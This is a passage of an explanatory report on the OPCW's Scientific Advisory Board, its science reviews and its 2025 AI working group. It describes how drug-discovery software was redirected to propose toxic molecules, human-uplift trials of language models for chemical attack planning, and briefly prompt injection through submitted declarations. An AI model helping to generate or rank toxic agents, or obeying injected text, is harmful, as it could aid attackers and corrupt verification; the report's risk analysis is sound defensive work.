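# The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board: science advice for the Chemical Weapons Convention, including AI

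## The Board's mandate and its five-yearly science reviews

The Scientific Advisory Board is a panel of 25 independent experts who advise the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 29 April 1997 that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. Chemistry has changed a good deal since negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the Board's job is to keep the OPCW informed of those changes. It reports on its sessions, answers specific questions, and about every five years writes a long review of science for the meeting at which governments examine how the Convention is working.

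### What the Convention bans and who runs it

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical, or a precursor for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a water utility to keep chlorine for treating water but prohibits anyone from putting the same chlorine in a munition.

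The Schedules, which are narrower than the ban, are three lists of chemicals that states must declare to the OPCW and open to inspection. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2003), the first of the five-yearly reviews, the Board explained why the lists do not define the ban. Every chemical then in Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, had been public knowledge for more than twenty years, so a ban confined to the lists would have missed any agent that was new or still secret. The Board also accepted that inspectors cannot look for everything, and that keeping verification "acceptable, feasible, and affordable" means tolerating some risk. Much of the Board's advice since then concerns what the ban covers but routine inspections do not.

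The governments bound by the Convention, its States Parties, make decisions through the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's highest decision-making body. An Executive Council of 41 states from five regional groups handles day-to-day business and usually settles proposals before the Conference sees them, according to *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench about how the Board was founded. The Director-General heads the permanent staff, the Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. About every five years the Conference holds a special session, the Review Conference, where Article VIII requires it to take scientific and technological developments into account.

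### How the Board came about

France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, arguing that new science could undermine verification. According to The Trench, which draws on a doctoral thesis by Katie Smallwood, delegations deliberately kept the wording vague so that each could read it in its own way. They left open how far the Board would belong to the Director-General and how far to the states. The vagueness got the idea into the treaty but postponed the disagreement. A Preparatory Commission worked from 1993 to 1997 without agreeing on terms of reference. The Conference adopted them on 5 December 1997, seven months after the Convention took effect, and the Board held its first session in September 1998.

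Article VIII sets out the mandate in two paragraphs. Paragraph 21(h) directs the Director-General to establish the Board to advise him, so that he can give specialised advice to the Conference, the Council or States Parties. Under paragraph 45, he appoints the members in consultation with States Parties and can set up temporary working groups of experts on specific issues.

The OPCW decision *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) contains the Board's terms of reference, as the Conference amended them in December of that year. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General chooses 25, considering the spread of disciplines and regions. Members may come from universities, industry, or defence and military organisations. They must be citizens of States Parties, but they serve as individuals, for three years, and may serve two terms in a row. Their tasks include following relevant science,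 assessing inspection methods at the Director-General's request, and advising on States Parties' proposed changes to the Schedules.

The OPCW's budget covers travel and daily expenses for only one Board meeting a year, and any other meeting must cost the organisation nothing. The Board has met more often (it issued eight session reports between June 2013 and March 2018), and outside funders have paid for its workshops.

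The rules of procedure, which the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) reprints, give members' independence some protection. Members must disclose anything that could affect their impartiality. Each year they must also disclose who paid for them to attend extra meetings, which the OPCW does not fund. The Board adopts its reports by consensus, and where members cannot agree on a conclusion, the report is to reflect the minority view "as appropriate". Other arrangements limit members' independence. Governments draw up the list of candidates, and members may communicate formally with States Parties only through the Secretariat. The Board also deliberates in closed session, so outsiders can read its conclusions but have little means of seeing how much members debated them.

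### From a question to a decision

The Board handles questions too large for an ordinary session mainly through temporary working groups. Under the rules of procedure, the Director-General writes a mandate that sets the group's issue and deadline. A Board member chairs the group, and outside experts join it. The group sends its report to the Chair of the Board, with a copy to the Director-General. The Board reviews the report and may comment on it, but must attach the group's unmodified text to its own annual report so that states can compare the specialists' view with the Board's.

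The case of biomedical samples shows how the process works and how slow it can be. When someone alleges a chemical attack, samples from the casualties may be the best evidence available, especially in a remote place where no trace of a munition survives. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2002) records that in September 2002 the Board still owed the Director-General a recommendation on how to analyse such samples, and expected a working group to form in 2003. In its 2003 review, the Board asked for that group again. The Director-General replied that he would create it soon after the Review Conference, and attributed the delay partly to the OPCW's recent financial difficulties.

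The group met three times. Its advice, which appears in the second review, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2008), mostly concerned the order of the work. The OPCW's own laboratory should first compile methods and sources of reference materials. Practice exercises should start as soon as possible, but formal proficiency tests should wait until a number of laboratories had reached a minimum standard. The OPCW's laboratory planned a first exercise with a Dutch research organisation for 2008, more than five years after the question was left open. In his written response, the Director-General told States Parties about this plan, said that the OPCW still lacked the capability, and added that the Review Conference could usefully encourage them to take part.

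The Director-General also uses his response to sort the advice by who should act on it. In 2003 he told the Review Conference which findings needed its attention and which the Secretariat could handle, with proposals to go to the Council later where a change needed approval. For the first two reviews, his response preceded the Board's report in a single document, but since the third he has issued it separately. He also responds to the Board's ordinary sessions. In January 2017, for example, the OPCW issued his response to the twenty-fourth session as an Executive Council document.

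The Board's mandate allows it only to advise, so States Parties can reject its recommendations. Early on, the Board recommended that they treat the salt of a scheduled chemical like the chemical itself, since industry often converts one into the other for convenience and the end user sees no essential difference. States Parties rejected this advice on regulatory grounds. The Board noted the refusal in 2003 and again in 2008, and in 2012 it reaffirmed its opinion that there is no chemical reason for the distinction.

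### Five reviews compared

The table lists when each report reached States Parties, what went into it, and two of its recommendations on subjects other than AI. IUPAC is the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry.

| Review Conference | Report issued | Time before opening | Preparation | Two recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 23 April 2003 | 5 days | Interim report of September 2002, open to comment by States Parties; IUPAC study | Inspect more plants that make unscheduled chemicals; set up a group on biomedical samples |
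| 2008 | 28 February 2008 | Under 6 weeks | Board deliberations; working groups on sampling and on biomedical samples | Practise the full handling of samples sent to outside laboratories; keep inspectors informed of new production methods |
| 2013 | 29 October 2012 | 5 months | Eight Board sessions; IUPAC workshop in Spiez; panel on future OPCW priorities | Strengthen contact with experts on the Biological Weapons Convention; review the testing of laboratories |
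| 2018 | 30 April 2018 | Nearly 7 months | 27 meetings and workshops; 453 presentations and briefings | Consider a review of the Schedules; combine all information on a state when verifying compliance |
| 2023 | 22 February 2023 | 12 weeks | 21 meetings and workshops; 227 presentations and briefings | Share data on newly scheduled chemicals; consider a group on chemicals that act on the central nervous system |

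The lead time matters because a delegation needs weeks, at least, to turn a technical finding into a negotiating position. The five days allowed in 2003 look far too short, although the interim report had gone out the previous autumn. The first review's position on amending the Schedules also changed before the final text. In September 2002 the Board saw "no compelling need at this stage" for amendment. It finished the review at a second sitting, which the OPCW's *Final Report of the Fifth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2003) dates to 4 and 5 February, and by then it considered amendment "not practical at this stage". The wording had moved from a judgement about chemistry to what sounds more like one about diplomacy. It is unclear whether comments from governments caused the change.

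The Board's position on the Schedules changed slowly. In 2008 it advised against adding large numbers of new toxic compounds, because each addition brings more reporting and verification work, and relied on the general purpose criterion instead. Ten years later, in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), it thought it worth considering a review of the lists, which negotiators had settled a quarter of a century earlier. By the fifth review, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), States Parties had added new entries to Schedule 1, and the Board complained that too little was known about them. It named six kinds of information that states should share, from analytical data to the performance of protective equipment and medical treatments.

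The reviews also examined the chemical industry. In 2003 the Board observed that manufacturers had built highly flexible plants to follow shifting demand, and that a small percentage of these could switch to making chemical weapons. It called an increase in inspections of plants outside the Schedules "prudent", provided that the OPCW did not weaken its checks on scheduled chemicals. It raised the issue again in 2008, when production was spreading to more countries and the boundary between chemistry and biology was blurring. Because the two sciences were converging, the third review, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), considered whether chemicals made by living cells count as "produced by synthesis", a phrase in the Convention's rules for some plants. The Board answered that any process designed to form a chemical should count,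 and gave the same answer in 2018. It thought biological methods were unlikely to be used to make the classic nerve and blister agents. It was concerned about toxins and bioregulators (substances that regulate processes in the body), which it feared might fall into a gap between the chemical and biological treaties.

The third review also contains the Board's most candid assessment of laboratories. By 2012 the OPCW had 22 designated laboratories, approved to analyse samples from its missions. The network had been expensive for both the OPCW and the laboratories, but none of them had yet analysed a sample from a real mission. Inspectors in the field could identify scheduled chemicals but had to send samples away if they suspected anything else, which the Board called a weakness in detecting a return of chemical weapons. In 2018 it recommended that a laboratory's readiness to handle real samples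 should count towards keeping its designation.

The Board reversed its position on discussing certain drugs that act on the central nervous system and can incapacitate people, which have interested some governments for law enforcement. In 2012 it objected to the label "non-lethal", since any chemical's toxicity depends on the dose and nobody can control the dose across a crowd. In 2018 it declared technical discussion of the subject "exhausted" and saw no value in reopening it while the scientific facts stayed the same. The Conference adopted a decision on these chemicals in December 2021, and in 2023 the Board recommended that the Director-General consider a working group on them. The Director-General, in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023), recalled a request that the Board keep the field under review and pointed to rapid change in the pharmaceutical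 industry. New science may have justified the Board's change of position, but the states' renewed interest probably mattered at least as much.

The Board's 2023 report covered almost as wide a range of subjects as its 2018 report, but its recommendations were more specific. Meetings and workshops for the 2018 review had a combined attendance of 747 and produced 32 reports, compared with 546 and 19 for the 2023 review. The pandemic explains some of the fall. The Director-General noted in his response that members could not meet in person for three years and had less time to consider developments. The number of main recommendations still rose from 41 to 45, though this count is a rough guide because the 2018 report has further, more detailed ones in an annex. In 2018 the Board had advised the Secretariat to start from the capabilities it needed and treat particular technologies as secondary.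 In 2023 it proposed trials of dried blood spots for storing samples, a proficiency test for toxins, and research on markers that would distinguish exposure to chlorine gas from exposure to related substances. It also looked beyond the destruction of declared stockpiles, due for completion that year, to weapons dumped at sea and the prevention of new ones. Both reports discussed AI, which was far more prominent in the 2023 one.

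### What IUPAC contributed

For the first review, the Board relied on chemists outside the OPCW for much of the initial survey. IUPAC's *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes a workshop in Bergen, Norway, in the summer of 2002, with 80 to 100 participants and an advisory board from 17 countries. The workshop led to a technical report for the OPCW and its member states, *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention (IUPAC Technical Report)*, in which Parshall, Pearson and colleagues (2002) evaluated advances in the chemical sciences.

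At its September 2002 session, the Board had the speakers' abstracts from the workshop and a near-final draft of the IUPAC report. It drew on them for observations about faster synthesis and screening of new compounds, which went into its 2003 review with some rewording. The main observation was that the early stages of developing a new agent might have become much shorter, while the later steps, from a toxic compound to an effective weapon, had changed far less. Tom Inch, who wrote the IUPAC report with three others, also sat on the Board. This overlap helped the findings reach the Board, but it also means that the report and the review are not two independent opinions.

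IUPAC's later influence on the Board is harder to trace. IUPAC and the OPCW held a joint workshop in Zagreb in April 2007 to help prepare the second Review Conference, and Balali-Mood, Steyn and colleagues (2008) summarised its findings and recommendations in *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention (IUPAC Technical Report)*. The Board's 2008 report does not mention the workshop. It does describe a joint project with IUPAC on teaching and professional ethics, with meetings in Oxford, Moscow and Bologna and classroom material on the multiple uses of chemicals. The workshop may well have shaped the members' thinking, since the Director-General credited them with using wide input from the scientific community, but the documents do not show whether any specific sentence in the report came from it.

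For the third review, the Board named IUPAC's February 2012 workshop in Spiez, Switzerland, among its sources. For the fourth, it did more of the organising itself. It listed four workshops, all with European Union funding, including one on emerging technologies in Rio de Janeiro in July 2017 and one on trends in chemical production in Zagreb that October. The Board credited "external partners" without naming them, so IUPAC's share is unclear from the list. The Board then considered the material at its ordinary sessions, and the OPCW recorded the last inputs and the final recommendations at the twenty-seventh, in March 2018.

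### What expert review can establish

Reviews like this are good at showing which way a field is moving, especially when the same body repeats them. In its first report, for example, the Board noted the emerging use of microreactors, which are very small continuous production units. In its second, it found them more common in research laboratories but spreading into industrial production "more slowly than some had predicted".

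Expert review also exposes gaps in the literature, because specialists notice when papers they would expect to find are missing, as with the 2023 findings on newly scheduled chemicals. But secrecy about chemical weapons limits this method. In 2012 the Board looked at reports of a new class of nerve agents called Novichoks and concluded that it had too little peer-reviewed information to assess them. This conclusion accurately described the open literature but gave governments almost no information about whether the agents existed. The Board also removed the references to the scientific literature from its 2023 report. States Parties may request a full version, but other readers have to trust that the evidence supports the conclusions.

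In 2008 the Board also judged that turning a newly discovered toxic compound into a chemical weapon would take "a major offensive programme". This judgement deserves weight because it rests on the members' knowledge of chemistry and of past weapons programmes. However, it is not a probability, and it has little bearing on attackers who would settle for something cruder, a possibility the Board had raised in 2003. In 2018 the Board warned against confusing what is technologically possible with what someone has demonstrated, and said that few published articles had assessed what was realistic.

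How likely anyone is to misuse a development depends on intentions, resources and secret work, and the Board has no access to intelligence beyond confidential information that states choose to submit. In its first review, the Board declined to speculate about the likelihood of an attack with an unscheduled chemical or to assess how vulnerable States Parties were to one.

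## Evidence on AI as a chemical weapons risk

Discussions of AI and chemical weapons usually start from a computer experiment that Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published in 2022. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to search for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats had asked the company to talk about how someone might misuse such software. The scientists said they had never thought about this before.

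### The 2022 experiment

Drug-discovery software proposes molecules and scores them, normally marking down any that look toxic. Researchers set the software to favour toxicity instead, and it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software rated more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

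The researchers did all of this on a computer, without making or testing any of the molecules. Because the results had made them uneasy, they also chose not to narrow down the list. A news release from Lentzos's university, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), describes the molecules as "highly toxic", although the software had only estimated their toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review article from October 2026, more precisely describes the experiment as showing how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system and how many candidates the search then yields, but not that any particular molecule is toxic.

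Urbina and his colleagues called their experience a "wake-up call" for their field. They worried that companies that make molecules to order were poorly regulated. They proposed controlled access to models, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and earlier ethics training for students, especially those in computing.

The main reply came from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University's biodefence programme, who told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help to produce a weapon. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

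Both can be right, because the experiment concerns only the earliest stage of developing an agent, which the Board already thought in 2003 might be getting faster. It also does not show that AI helps amateurs, since the people who ran it were professional drug designers using their own company's software.

### AI on the Board's agenda, 2012 to 2024

The Board was already following the subject, though not closely. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of the working group that the Director-General later set up, traces this interest to the 2012 review, in which the Board noted the growth of chemical databases. Participants discussed uses of AI at the Board's 2017 workshop in Brazil, held with IUPAC and other scientific bodies. The 2018 review had a section on big data, informatics and AI, but recommended only that the Board and the Secretariat continue to assess these fields,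 along with computational chemistry.

The Board followed up with a two-day workshop in June 2022, three months after the Urbina paper appeared. Members looked at drug discovery, automation and chemical synthesis planning. In its 2023 review, the Board named AI, additive manufacturing and biotechnology among the most notable advances. It recommended that the OPCW "closely monitor" AI-assisted chemistry and consider its opportunities as well as its risks. In his response, the Director-General found the spread of AI particularly striking. The language had become more urgent in five years, but the Board still advised keeping watch, and in neither recommendation did it specify what finding should prompt the OPCW to act.

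The OPCW's work on AI sped up in 2024. In April the Director-General brought ten outside experts, two of them Board members, to the OPCW for a two-day meeting. In July he told the Executive Council that he would set up a temporary working group on AI, which the Board had recommended, according to the OPCW (2025) record of the Board's thirty-ninth session. In October Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat for 190 participants from 46 States Parties. An OPCW (2025) note on the conference stresses that all regions should have access to the benefits of AI, reflecting many governments' interest in more than weapons.

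### The working group of 2025

The group had 15 members from 14 States Parties and a mandate from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a Board member who works for the consultancy Accenture, chaired it. The full group met three times, in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, and held shorter online meetings in between. It heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from Secretariat staff. Four subgroups covered synthesis and automation, data management, prediction and sensors, and simulation and training. The report came out in March 2026 with 16 recommendations. Seven (numbers 1 to 6, and 14) concern the risks, and the others mostly concern inspection, staffing, training and capacity building.

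Four members came from companies or commercial data providers: Google DeepMind, Accenture, Chemical.AI, and the chemical information supplier CAS. OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) lists Michael Kuiper, of Google DeepMind, as leader of the subgroup on synthesis and automation, which produced most of the findings on misuse. Members like these know the tools far better than most diplomats or inspectors do, but their employers have a stake in the outcome. Chemical.AI, for example, sells synthesis-planning software, and the group recommended that the Secretariat keep a list of the companies that offer it. There is no sign that these interests softened the findings, which are not reassuring about such products and which the whole group had to agree on.

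The group also disclosed that it had used AI to write the report. Over several months, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined members' contributions into draft text, which human experts reviewed. In an annex, the group judged the output better than either people or AI could have produced alone, but it made no comparison to support this. It also did not mark which passages the model had drafted, so readers cannot tell which sentences specialists wrote and which they only approved. This is a drawback in a document whose authority rests on expert judgement.

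### Does AI replace practical expertise?

On misuse, the group argues that AI reduces the practical expertise someone needs to make a toxic chemical, and that automated and remote laboratories let that person design an experiment without working at a bench. It concludes that authorities that watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment will therefore see less.

The group wrote that anyone trying to make highly toxic chemicals illicitly historically needed tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down), as well as ingredients, equipment and suppliers. AI tools can now help plan how to make a molecule, and the group concluded that this lowers the technical barriers to planning and saves time.

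The OPCW report's sources on this are mostly reviews of AI in industrial chemistry and papers describing particular models. They support the claim about planning. But the tacit knowledge the group described is in troubleshooting, optimisation and scaling up, and a better plan supplies only part of that knowledge. The group relied largely on an article about synthetic biology for the idea that AI may "deskill" complex work. It also cited the Urbina experiment to illustrate that AI can reduce the need for expertise, which is an odd choice because drug-discovery specialists ran that experiment. The report's chapter on synthesis and automation cites no trial comparing what people achieve with and without AI.

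Most such trials concern biology. The most relevant appears in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, mainly at Amazon. Participants in the chemical part had taken at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in it. Some had only a search engine and other public tools, and others had help from a language model. They wrote plans for simulated attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. A further comparison tested whether the model improved plans that participants had already written without it.

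Some of the assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material advantage over public tools only for radiological weapons, not chemical ones. This is probably the best direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the claim that current AI readily turns a beginner into a capable chemical attacker. However, the study could have missed a small effect, because the researchers required any effect to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They left out trained chemists, who might gain more or less than beginners, and they ran the study before release, so its results may not hold for later models. Participants only wrote plans, so the study cannot show whether AI would help with the practical work, where the group thought the traditional barrier lay.

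Developers' own tests of chemical risk tend to be more limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, combines four kinds of evidence on biological weapons, including a trial with human participants, and calls the model's added contribution "immaterial" compared with openly available models. For chemical weapons, it reports a multiple-choice knowledge test and warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate operational capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes misuse testing in general as methodologically immature and often opaque. Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that no developer's report had met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

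Evidence from biology is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as those using only the internet. The institute also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. This suggests that models can pass on some practical skill as well as book knowledge.

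Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that a lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than a lack of knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, citing among other examples a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes manage difficult chemistry, but it involved an explosive rather than a chemical weapon, and a single success doesn't show how many others failed. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the barrier was lower than the working group assumed even before AI, and good written instructions matter more.

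Intelligence agencies may know of attempts that researchers do not. On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. Outsiders cannot tell what a warning like this is based on, so it adds little to the published evidence.

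AI clearly makes it easier to plan chemical work. It remains unproven whether AI can replace the practical skill needed to make a chemical weapon, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that would settle the question. There are good reasons not to run such a trial with dangerous chemicals, but researchers could learn a good deal by using harmless substitutes.

### Laboratories at a distance

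The claim about laboratories has firmer support because these laboratories already exist. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends digital instructions and the provider's equipment carries out the experiment, with all the materials staying at the provider's site. A RAND study cited by the working group identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. Teodoro Laino of IBM told the group's first meeting that his team's AI platform had been programming robotic synthesis equipment since 2019.

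It is less clear how much these laboratories would help someone with bad intentions. The group reports that advanced research centres are still the main users of automated laboratories. One review it cites found the future of these laboratories hard to predict because of cost, intellectual property, and safety and security concerns. According to the same review, the security problems are manageable with clear human accountability and strong cybersecurity. The group's chapter describes no case of a customer misusing such a laboratory.

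Someone still has to do the physical work, but here it is a company, which can check who the customer is and what the order involves. For a would-be poisoner, this route would be easier than using an unmonitored private laboratory if the company is careless, but may be harder if it checks carefully. The risk therefore depends on how providers behave, and the group had little evidence about that.

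### What purchase monitoring would miss

When a customer works remotely and a laboratory provider buys the chemicals, the purchase records identify the provider. The group concluded that monitoring procurement might then give "only a partial picture". It said this could happen "in principle" and cited no study of whether it does.

The reasoning is sound for someone who combines AI design with a remote laboratory willing to make the product. It does not apply to someone who uses AI for planning and then works at home or in a rented unit, because that person still has to obtain chemicals and equipment. Remote work also leaves its own traces, such as user accounts, submitted jobs and activity logs. The OPCW report treats controls on these as a complement to existing methods, which seems right, although a tool run on someone's own computer would leave no such record with a provider.

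The OPCW's routine inspections start from what states declare. According to the OPCW summary of the group's first meeting, Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, said that new synthesis techniques could allow production below the thresholds for declaration, and she questioned whether a system built on the Schedules could remain effective. She also reported that almost a third of States Parties had yet to pass national laws to enforce their obligations, which had led to significant underreporting. The lack of these laws has nothing to do with AI, and at present it probably leaves far more chemical activity hidden from the OPCW than remote laboratories do.

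### Monitoring, outreach and warning signs

The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the group's first six recommendations rely on observation and persuasion. Recommendation 1 is to keep monitoring AI through staff assessments, expert meetings or small groups of Board members. Recommendation 2 extends this monitoring to automated laboratories and adds technical exercises, so that the Secretariat can judge real uses for itself. Recommendation 2 is the most valuable of the six because the exercises could begin to supply the evidence that the misuse argument lacks.

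Three recommendations concern contact with people outside the OPCW. Recommendation 3 calls for closer ties with organisations that work on AI safety, among others. Under recommendation 4, the Secretariat would keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI synthesis tools, paying special attention to those that give the public access without checks, and would try to make vendors aware of the Convention. Recommendation 5 proposes partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers. The group also discussed having vendors verify users' identities, screen requests for prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. These ideas came partly from proposals for biological AI tools. The OPCW can only encourage these steps, and vendors of the tools with the fewest safeguards may be the least willing to cooperate.

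Recommendation 6 is for a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. The group suggested four:

- someone acquires or makes scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate context;
- unusual patterns of queries appear on a synthesis platform;
- someone sends sensitive queries through an anonymised connection;
- someone rapidly develops new precursors or intermediates.

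The group presented these indicators as a starting point for workshops with experts from States Parties. The list needs that work, because toxicologists and drug designers routinely study dangerous molecules and the usefulness of the indicators depends heavily on what counts as a legitimate context. The group did not estimate how often the indicators would flag innocent users. Authorities would also need help from the platforms, which hold the records of queries. The indicators cover accidents and ignorance as well as malice, which makes them more useful for safety but harder to use as a clear trigger for an investigation.

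### The risk in studying unknown threats

Recommendation 14 is that the Secretariat explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known chemical weapons, including possible new ways of making them, and to predict properties that matter for detection and protection. The defensive case is strong because inspectors cannot easily recognise a substance without reference data, and those data have gaps even for the newest entries in Schedule 1. The group hoped that AI predictions would expose "blind spots" in the Schedules and let the OPCW prepare before an attack instead of after one.

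A catalogue of blind spots would also be useful to an attacker. Urbina and Ekins stopped at an unrefined list of predictions, and Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop there. The Secretariat would deliberately go further by ranking candidates by importance. The more accurate and complete the results, the more harm a leak could do. Keeping them secret would reduce that danger, but also keep them from many of the laboratories and emergency services they are supposed to benefit.

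Just before this recommendation, the OPCW report warns that property-prediction tools could help malicious users identify harmful chemicals, and calls for safeguards on training data, models and outputs. Yet the recommendation itself sets no conditions on who may run the searches, who may see the results, or when the work should stop.

Predicting how detectors would respond to chemicals already on the Schedules carries much less risk than searching for unknown agents or new production routes. The detector work helps inspectors without adding new candidate agents. The search creates the most sensitive information, and its defensive value is uncertain while its results are unconfirmed predictions. The Secretariat could reasonably begin with the known chemicals and leave the wider search until States Parties have agreed on rules for handling the results. Under the general purpose criterion,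 the legal ban does not depend on that search.

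## Evidence on using AI in inspections and investigations

About 90 States Parties send the OPCW declarations about relevant chemicals, facilities and trade, and its routine inspections are based on these. States can submit them in any of six official languages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, including printed pages, handwriting and various electronic files, and staff have to type in the contents. The OPCW working group on AI found that declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The archives also contain undigitised paper records and old scans of poor quality.

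As a result, the OPCW has almost three decades of data that it cannot easily search for inconsistencies. The group's strongest case for AI is that it could make this search easier.

### From paper form to searchable record

Recommendation 7 is for a "human-in-the-loop" system, in which a person checks and approves the AI's output before anyone uses it. Software would first convert each declaration, old or new, into machine-readable text and translate it into English where necessary. Bilingual reviewers would check the translation, because the same compound can have different names in different languages and naming systems. The software would then extract the relevant facts, such as the chemical, quantity and trading partner, into a standard structure. An expert would compare each record with the original, correct any errors and approve it for storage in a secure database. Staff could search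 the database by meaning as well as by exact words, so a query about "organophosphorus chemical weapons" would also find entries on nerve agents.

The group expects such a system to make mismatched trade figures easier to spot. In an invented example, Country A declares that it exported 17 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical to Country B last year. Country B submits a handwritten form, which the software reads as 11 tonnes of imports. The software flags the six-tonne gap and gives the handwritten figure a low confidence score.

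A staff member then checks the form. If the figure on it is 17, the software misread it, and the reviewer corrects the extracted record. If the figure is 11, it stays, even if the reviewer suspects that an official in Country B made a mistake, because the OPCW must not rewrite a state's declaration. The figures alone cannot show whether someone diverted six tonnes, so the reviewer has to consider innocent explanations, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, and decide whether to ask the two governments about the difference.

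The opposite error is more dangerous. If Country B wrote 11 and the software read 17, the two declarations would appear to match and the software would not flag the discrepancy. Only the expert's check of the record could catch this, and an expert may be checking less carefully by page 1,500 of a long declaration. The group warned about over-reliance on automated output. It expected faster processing overall, but did not estimate how much time the OPCW would save once experts had reviewed every record. It cited a cut of roughly 75% in the time needed to prepare data for AI models, but that figure concerns financial services and comes from Precisely, a company that sells data-quality software.

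### The nuclear precedent

The group borrowed much of this design from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA described the agency's tools to the group in September 2025, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). The IAEA's safeguards department already used AI every day to transcribe, translate and sort open-source information. Another tool helped staff enter data from paper reports, and a person verified the results. Tools for analysing satellite images and surveillance footage were still prototypes. Schneeweiss saw potential for AI to do easy tasks more efficiently, rather than to do things people can't.

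This is good support for the declarations system. Recommendation 8 would have the Secretariat look for other uses of AI in verification, such as remote sensing, risk assessment and finding anomalies. The support for that is weaker because the IAEA was still developing some comparable tools. The summary of Schneeweiss's talk also gives no error rates or measurements of time saved. It shows that another treaty inspectorate finds such tools worth having, but not how well they would work on chemical declarations.

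The proposed safeguards also follow the IAEA's practice. The OPCW would keep every declaration as the state submitted it, including any mistakes. The software would run on computers isolated from outside networks. An audit trail would record who validated, approved and later opened each record. Qualified staff would make all decisions about what a declaration means for verification.

Isolation addresses the most obvious objection, that confidential information might leak to the company behind a commercial AI model. It gives less protection against people inside the organisation. A searchable database gathers in one place information that used to be scattered across paper files, so a dishonest or careless employee could expose more at once. The group proposed strict access controls and encryption to address this risk. Isolation also cannot stop a "prompt injection", in which text in a document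 acts as an instruction to the AI model, because the system still has to take in declarations, which could contain such text. The group proposed checking incoming material and monitoring the system continuously.

States also need to trust the result. A government questioned because software flagged something will want to know where the flag came from, and the audit trail should show whether the software or a reviewer made any mistake. The group wants the OPCW to fully inform States Parties about its use of AI, which seems essential.

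Recommendation 13 is for a chatbot on the same kind of isolated system. It would translate, summarise and draft documents, help with buying equipment, and give inspectors quick access to technical information about devices and chemical processes. The group wants a person to validate the chatbot's answers before anyone uses them. This is easy for a draft email but harder when an inspector needs an answer during a site visit.

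### Identifying unknown substances

Chemists usually identify a substance by its measured signature. A mass spectrometer, for instance, breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses as a pattern called a spectrum. Software then searches a library of known substances for a matching spectrum. This works very well for familiar industrial chemicals in controlled conditions, but not for a new compound, which has no entry in the library.

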